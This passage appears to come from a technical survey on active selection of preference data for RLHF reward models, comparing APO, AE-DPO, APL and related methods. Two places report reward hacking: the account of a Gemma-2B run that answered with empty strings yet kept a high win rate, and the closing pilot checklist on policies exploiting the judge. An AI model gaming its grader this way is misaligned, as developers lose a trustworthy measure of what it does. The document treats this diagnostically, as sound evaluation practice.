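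Zanette and colleagues tested their method on search-ranking data from Yahoo against a baseline that picked documents at random. Both used the same stream of queries, so only the choice of documents differed. The method matched or beat the baseline in most of the settings they tried, and its gains were clearest when there were few samples.

Any algorithm with a bound on its cumulative regret also gives an average guarantee. Suppose prompts arrive at random and the algorithm's expected regret over T rounds is of order d√T, where regret is measured on the response its current policy would give. We can then deploy the policy from one of the T rounds, chosen at random. A new user's prompt has the same distribution as the prompt in that round, so the expected loss is the expected regret divided by T, which is of order d/√T.

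### A check before buying labels

A developer can calculate g for uniform sampling before paying for a single label:

1. Compute the feature difference z for the pair that labellers would see for each prompt.
2. Average z zᵀ over the pool to get V(u).
3. Compute zᵀV(u)⁻¹z for every pair. The average should equal d, which is a useful test of the code.
4. Divide the largest value by d.

If g/d is close to 1, uniform sampling covers every direction about as well as any design can. When g/d is 1.5, for example, a perfect worst-prompt design would save at most a third of the labels. The developer might as well draw prompts at random and put the effort into getting better responses or more careful labellers. Learners can still save labels by skipping pairs whose order is already clear, but g doesn't measure that saving.

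The ratio is 111 for the example pool and 5,000 for the pool with one odd prompt. When the ratio is this large, the next step is to read the prompts with the highest values. Some may be garbled text, which the developer can delete before repeating the calculation. Others may be rare questions where a wrong answer would do harm, and these should get their own labels.

A simple compromise is to spend half of the budget on uniform sampling and half on a worst-prompt design. Each half contributes at least half the information its method would give with the full budget, so every squared width is at most twice what either method would give with the full budget. In the pool with 100 features, this split does practically as well as the best design for the average value (last row of the table). Chaudhuri and colleagues and Brunskill and colleagues use similar mixtures in their algorithms, mainly to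 make their proofs work. A developer who wants the best design for the average can instead solve the semidefinite program, which took less than an hour on the warfarin data.

For features taken from a language model, the ratio g/d may be small simply because d is large relative to N. Since g can't exceed N, the ratio can't exceed N/d. With 10,000 prompts and the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, it is at most about 2.4, even if the pool contains a question unlike any other. In so many dimensions, nearly every prompt is unusual in some way, so the best design has to spread its labels almost as widely as uniform sampling does.

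But that comparison applies only to budgets large enough to reach all 4,096 directions. With fewer labels, the developer should add (λ/T)I to V(u) before inverting it, then compare the largest value with what a few dozen steps of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm can reach on the same pool with the same term added. The original comparison also works if the developer first projects the features to fewer dimensions, as Mukherjee and colleagues did.

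## Running the selection on a language model and what experiments found

APO's guarantee covers a learner that buys one label at a time and refits the reward model after each one. For language models, Das and colleagues use a simpler batch version. It starts from a fixed list of triples, each made up of a prompt and two responses:

1. Run the fine-tuned language model over every triple, store the feature difference z, and set V = λI.
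2. Compute the width ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} of every triple and send the B widest to labellers.
3. Take gradient steps on the logistic loss over all the labels so far.
4. Add z zᵀ to V for each of the B triples. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
5. Train the language model with PPO against the latest reward estimate.

This version drops the averaging of estimates and replaces the weighted matrix H_t with V_t, which takes less computation. Widths under V_t don't depend on the labellers' answers, so if the features are fixed, a developer can choose all the queries before collecting any labels.

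### What the shortcuts cost

A batch can fill up with near-duplicates because the widths stay the same while the learner selects it. In the example pool with B = 100, the medicines triple has the longest z and the 6,000 cooking triples tie for second, so the first batch contains the medicines question once and 99 cooking questions that all carry the same information. The second batch contains the medicines question once and 99 travel questions. After 1,000 labels, the medicines question has received ten, while querying one question at a time would have given it about 500.

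With fixed features this is easy to avoid. After picking a triple with feature difference u, the learner can update every other squared width immediately:

new ‖z‖² = old ‖z‖² − (zᵀV⁻¹u)² / (1 + ‖u‖²),

where all the norms use the old V⁻¹. For 10,000 triples and 4,096 features, each pick takes about 75 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. The learner can then choose triples one by one and still send them out in batches of any size.

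The problem is harder if the developer also trains the layers below the last one, because the features then change and the stored differences go out of date. To refresh them, the developer has to run the network over all 20,000 responses again and rebuild V from the labelled pairs. For a model with 7 billion parameters and texts of 1,000 tokens, this should take well under an hour on one data-centre GPU. However, APO's guarantee no longer applies when the features change.

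Memory is a problem only if the matrix also covers those lower layers. At four bytes per entry, a d × d matrix takes 2.4 megabytes for the 768 features of small GPT-2 and 67 megabytes for 4,096 features. But developers often train a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the network, and the matrix for an adapter with 10 million weights would take 400 terabytes.

A very small λ also strengthens APO's tendency to pick the most unusual pairs, including garbled text. In the workshop version, Das and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁵. In a direction with no labels, the width is then 316 times the length of z, while a triple that already has a label always has a width below 1.

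### Using each label once

Refitting also adds computation. A learner that collects 10,000 labels one at a time, and refits with one pass over all its data after each label, processes about 50 million labels in total. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using each label once and then discarding it.

The method is a form of online mirror descent. It moves the estimate a little for each new label, and penalises movement in directions that earlier labels have already settled. For a label y on feature difference z, the new estimate minimises

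g·θ + ½ w (z·(θ − θ_t))² + (1/(2η)) ‖θ − θ_t‖²_{H_t}

over all θ of length at most S. Here g = (σ(z·θ_t) − y) z is the gradient of the loss on the new label, w = σ′(z·θ_t) is the slope and η is a step size. The first two terms approximate the loss on the new label, and the third stands in for all the old ones. The learner then adds σ′(z·θ_{t+1}) z zᵀ to H_t and never revises that slope.

With the slopes frozen, updating this matrix takes about as much computation as updating V_t, and the matrix still gives less weight to predictable labels. The frozen slopes can be somewhat wrong. In the three-round example from earlier, with λ = 1/6,400 and η = 1, the first label would put the medicines difference at about 2 and fix its slope at 0.105, while the slope at the true difference of 1.2 is 0.178. APO's full refit started further off, at 0.018, but reached 0.126 one label later.

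For active data collection, Li and colleagues query the pair with the largest width under this matrix and prove that R(T) is Õ(d√(κ/T)), the same rate as APO's. The memory and computation needed for each update do not grow with the number of labels. Widths can also only shrink, so APO's reason for averaging its estimates no longer applies.

A developer with a fixed pool will hardly notice this saving, because fitting a last layer to a few thousand labels takes seconds, while a human label can take minutes. The saving matters more for a product that collects feedback from its users continuously.

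### How reliable the uncertainty estimates are

The width does not account for errors below the last layer. Other methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions. An ensemble trains several reward heads on the same network and measures how far apart their scores are. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its output varies.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ensemble and last-layer methods on accuracy and calibration. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses' rewards don't overlap, and an accurate model makes many confident predictions that are right and few that are wrong. A model is well calibrated if the win rates that labellers produce fall inside its predicted bounds. Both criteria are needed because a model with very wide intervals would do well on calibration without making any confident predictions.

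The choice of uncertainty method mattered less than the model's size and initialisation. Most earlier work started from a generic pretrained model, and *RewardUQ* suggests that much of it would have done better with a model already tuned for reward modelling. A developer should probably choose the starting model before comparing ensembles with ellipsoids.

Intervals for individual rewards can also be misleading when the goal is to estimate reward differences. Suppose two responses have features (0.5, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.8), where θ₁ is known to be 2 but θ₂ could be anywhere between −3 and 3. The rewards are 1.0 ± 2.4 and 0.2 ± 2.4, so the intervals overlap almost completely. But the difference is exactly 0.8, because the second feature is the same for both responses and the uncertainty about θ₂ cancels. With an ensemble, uncertainty should therefore be measured by the spread of the members'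 reward differences. Adding the spreads of the two rewards can send labellers a pair even when the members already agree on which response is better.

APO uses only the ranking of the intervals, so errors in their overall scale matter less for it than for rules that check whether an interval excludes zero.

### APO with GPT-2 and Gemma

Das and colleagues first tested batch APO by having GPT-2 continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. They generated 10,000 pairs of continuations, used a sentiment classifier to decide which in each pair was better, and set aside 2,000 pairs for testing. Each prompt came with one fixed pair, so the experiment isolated the choice of prompts.

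The reward model trained on 400 labels chosen by APO (5% of the training data) was more accurate than the one trained on 3,200 labels chosen at random (40%). To train policies, Das and colleagues used 10% of the data with APO and 40% with random selection. Their comparison also included AE-DPO, the reward-based method of Mehta and colleagues, and active preference learning (APL), a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues that relies on the entropy of the model's output.

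| Selection method | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| APO | 72% |
| AE-DPO | 62% |
| APL | 56% |
| Random | 54% |

The theorem can't explain this result. With 768 features and 400 labels, d/√T is already 38 before multiplying by √κ and the constants, and at least 368 directions have no label. The lower bounds give a rough minimum of d²/4, or about 147,000 labels, which is far above the budget. Something must have made this problem easier for APO, probably that positive tone depends on only a few directions in GPT-2's features.

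The set-up also made it easier to do well with few labels. The classifier's labels contain no noise, so each pair needs only one. And before selection began, Das and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2 on the preferred reviews from all 8,000 training pairs. Random selection had the same advantage, so the comparison is still fair in that respect, but the reward model drew on more preference information than the 400 labels alone provided.

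The size of the gap is also odd, because a random 3,200 of 8,000 pairs should cover the common directions well. One possible reason is that APO picks pairs with long feature-difference vectors, which produce large gradients and probably show a clear contrast in tone. A reward model trained for a limited number of steps would learn faster from such pairs. If so, part of APO's advantage comes from faster optimisation, and training the random baseline for longer might reduce it.

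AE-DPO and APL were designed for DPO, while APO's policy was trained with PPO, so the training method may also explain some of the difference between them.

The second experiment used Gemma-2b and single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. A 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral played the part of the true reward. Das and colleagues sorted the pairs by how much this model preferred the chosen response, then built the training set from unequal shares of each group:

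| Reward difference | Pairs available | Pairs in the training set | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | About 7,500 | 4,500 | 43% | 56% |
| 1 to 3 | About 6,500 | 2,500 | 38% | 31% |
| Above 3 | About 3,300 | 1,000 | 19% | 13% |

They did this to highlight the value of careful selection, and they expected random sampling to perform poorly. APO doesn't use the estimated reward difference, but near-ties probably have shorter feature differences on average, so it would tend to skip them. Some of the hardest pairs have a negative difference, so the dataset's label contradicts the model that later graded the results.

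APO's policy beat the starting model 55% of the time, while the policy trained on randomly selected prompts beat it 40% of the time. Unless there were many ties, training on random prompts therefore made Gemma worse. A baseline that makes the model worse needs fixing before it is a useful comparison, so this result is weak evidence about how many labels active selection saves.

Das and colleagues also found that, for a given number of labels, accuracy was higher with 20 batches than with 5. This may be because smaller batches should contain fewer near-duplicates. But the workshop version describes ten passes of training after every batch, so the 20-batch runs would also have had four times as many rounds of training.

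By contrast, APO did no better than uniform sampling in the simulated test by Mukherjee and colleagues.

### AE-Borda-DPO and AE-DPO

Mehta and colleagues ran eight experiments with newer and larger models. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on various combinations of four datasets: Anthropic's conversations, Reddit posts with ranked comments, instructions for writing haikus, and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

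AE-Borda-DPO, the method used in these experiments, chooses both prompts and responses. It draws a large batch of prompts, samples responses from the current policy and from the starting model, and keeps the prompts that AE-Borda's rule ranks highest. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. GPT-4o judged the trained policies, with each pair of answers presented in both orders because language-model judges can favour an answer for its position.

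AE-Borda-DPO generally beat uniform sampling, especially late in training, and Mehta and colleagues report that the largest gains exceeded 13%. They describe their results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could run each experiment only a few times. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size. The method changes how both prompts and responses are chosen, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

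The *Jeopardy!* data test a case closer to the rare dangerous answer in the example pool. A correct answer ranks best, no answer second and a wrong answer worst. On questions it would have got wrong, a model trained with AE-Borda-DPO learned to give no answer more often than one trained with uniform sampling, though both rarely did so. Neither became noticeably better at answering. Mehta and colleagues had expected this, since learning one fact doesn't teach a model another.

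They also tested AE-DPO on existing pairs, where it could only choose prompts. With Llama-7B and 100,000 training samples, it outperformed the other methods late in training, including one that chose prompts by the variance of the model's log-probabilities. This supports using an interval's position as well as its length, but these results were also noisy, and 100,000 samples is not a small budget.

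AE-DPO adds up the uncertainty of every token in a response, so the interval widens as the response gets longer. The printed formula for a token's standard deviation squares the log-probabilities without subtracting their mean. This is probably a misprint, but code that follows it literally would measure how unlikely a token is instead of how much its log-probability varies across dropout runs.

### Random sampling as a strong baseline

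Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They tested active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained keeps writing new responses and a judge compares them. They used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2 and the safety model Beaver, to OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

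The active method tested was a version of APL. It first picks the prompts where the model's output has the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Neither step measures how uncertain a reward difference is, and the second nearly does the opposite, since it favours pairs that the model already separates widely. The experiment is therefore a fair test of APL but gives little direct evidence about interval width.

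Over the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and APL in 10 (a count from their tables). With GPT-5 judges, random selection was ahead in all six. Some of the results, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
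| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 93% | 72% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62% | 64% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

The last two columns give the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard benchmarks of general ability. Large drops usually came from a single run collapsing. In the first row, random selection has a standard deviation of 15.9 points, as would happen if one of the three runs lost about 28 points and the other two hardly changed.

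Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may help prevent such collapses in fragile models. It prevented them for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, under both Beaver and DeBERTa. But in the last row, APL was the method that collapsed. With Skywork as the judge of instruction-following, Qwen3-1.7B lost about 9.5 points under both methods. Three runs are too few to estimate how often a rare collapse happens.

The win rates aren't reliable evidence of quality either, because the judge that labelled the training data also graded the results. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, responses averaged 206 characters at the start. By step 500 the model answered all 16 test prompts with an empty string, but its win rate against the starting model was still above 70%.

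APL also took 20 times as long per round of querying and training, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra computation can cost more than it saves if an AI judge provides the labels at a cent or two per label. But three minutes of GPU time is a minor expense if each round uses 64 human labels at $0.10 to $0.70 each.

Oh and colleagues attribute the result to the strength of modern pretrained models. They argue that pretraining already gives the model most of what it needs, and that its own responses vary enough for it to learn well from random pairs. The large labelling budget may be another reason. Their settings imply at least 10,000 labelled pairs per run, drawn from a pool of 10,000 examples, and choosing prompts can't help much if the budget can cover nearly all of them. They didn't test smaller budgets or models above 7 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger.

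### Uncertain pairs and pairs with a large gap

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) labeled every prompt and varied only the method for choosing which two responses a large language model would judge. The candidate responses came from 30 language models, and an ensemble estimated the rewards and their uncertainty.

InfoMax, the method most like APO, picks the pair with the widest interval for the probability that one response wins. Unlike APO, it measures the interval on the probability scale, where near-ties look more uncertain, and adds the uncertainties of the two rewards. Two new methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, look for pairs where one response is probably much better than the other. All three methods need one comparison per prompt.

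| Method | Gain on four benchmarks after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, InfoMax was clearly worse than random pairs for DPO, and its 0.019 lead for reward models was just within the noise. DeltaUCB did better than random pairs on both.

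The apparent conflict with the theory arises because the theory is about estimating a reward, for which a label on a lopsided pair carries little information. DPO instead raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, so it gains from a good example next to a bad one even if the label was predictable. Melikidze and colleagues also point out that labels are less noisy when the gap is large. Their results for reward models fit the theory better, since selecting by uncertainty did no harm and may have helped slightly.

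With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 samples chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better models than 60,000 chosen at random. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 samples. Much of the DPO gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark graded by a language model, where DRTS gained 0.259 and random pairs gained 0.077. On school mathematics, the gains were 0.055 and 0.024.

The method saves labels but takes a lot of computation, because it gets responses from 30 models for every prompt. Melikidze and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work, so their results can't show whether choosing prompts helps. But the results do suggest that a developer who uses DPO should consider how to choose responses before how to choose prompts.

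Zhao and Jun's experiments test prompt selection, because each prompt comes with two fixed responses. They report that their design algorithm and their greedy rule consistently improved on existing methods, on both real preference datasets and synthetic data. They measured the reward model's accuracy and its performance in best-of-N sampling, where a language model generates N responses and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Best-of-N is close to the greedy policy in the theory and avoids the complications of PPO. The results support skipping pairs when it is already clear which response is better, but they don't show how a language model trained on the selected labels would perform.

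### Running a pilot

Because the results are so mixed, it is risky to spend a whole budget on active selection without a trial. A developer could divide the first 1,000 labels equally between active and random selection and train the same reward model on each half, with the same number of gradient steps and several random seeds. The test pairs must come from a separate random sample, because the pairs that an active method picks don't represent the pool. With 2,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

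If the active method also chooses responses, a third group is worth adding, with prompts drawn at random and, for each prompt, the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. As the previous section showed, this method has the same guarantee for average performance as APO has for the worst prompt. If it does as well as the full active method, the gain comes from choosing responses, and the developer can stop searching the pool for prompts.

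Several problems show up early:

- **The first batch is full of odd text.** When V = λI, the widest triples are simply those with the longest z. Someone should read them before they go to labellers. Broken formatting, empty responses and mixed languages are common reasons for a long z, and deleting them is cheaper than labelling them.
- **The chosen responses are unusually long.** The method may be measuring length, as the summed token uncertainties in AE-DPO would.
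- **Many queries in a batch look alike.** The learner isn't updating the widths between picks, or the batches are too large for features that keep changing.
- **Labellers often say that they can't choose.** The method is probably finding ambiguous prompts, which more labels won't make clearer.
- **A different base model gives a very different ranking.** The widths then say more about the network than about the prompts.
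- **The win rate rises while responses get shorter or benchmark scores fall.** The policy is exploiting the judge, and a better choice of prompts is unlikely to fix that.

If active selection shows no gain in the pilot, random sampling is the sensible choice for the rest of the budget, and all the pilot labels can still be used.

APO's theorem is about the worst prompt, but these language model experiments report average accuracy, win rates and benchmark scores. A developer who wants active selection to protect rare questions, like the one about medicines, needs a separate test set of such questions with several expert labels on each. Otherwise the pilot could show no gain even if active selection had corrected the errors on all of them.
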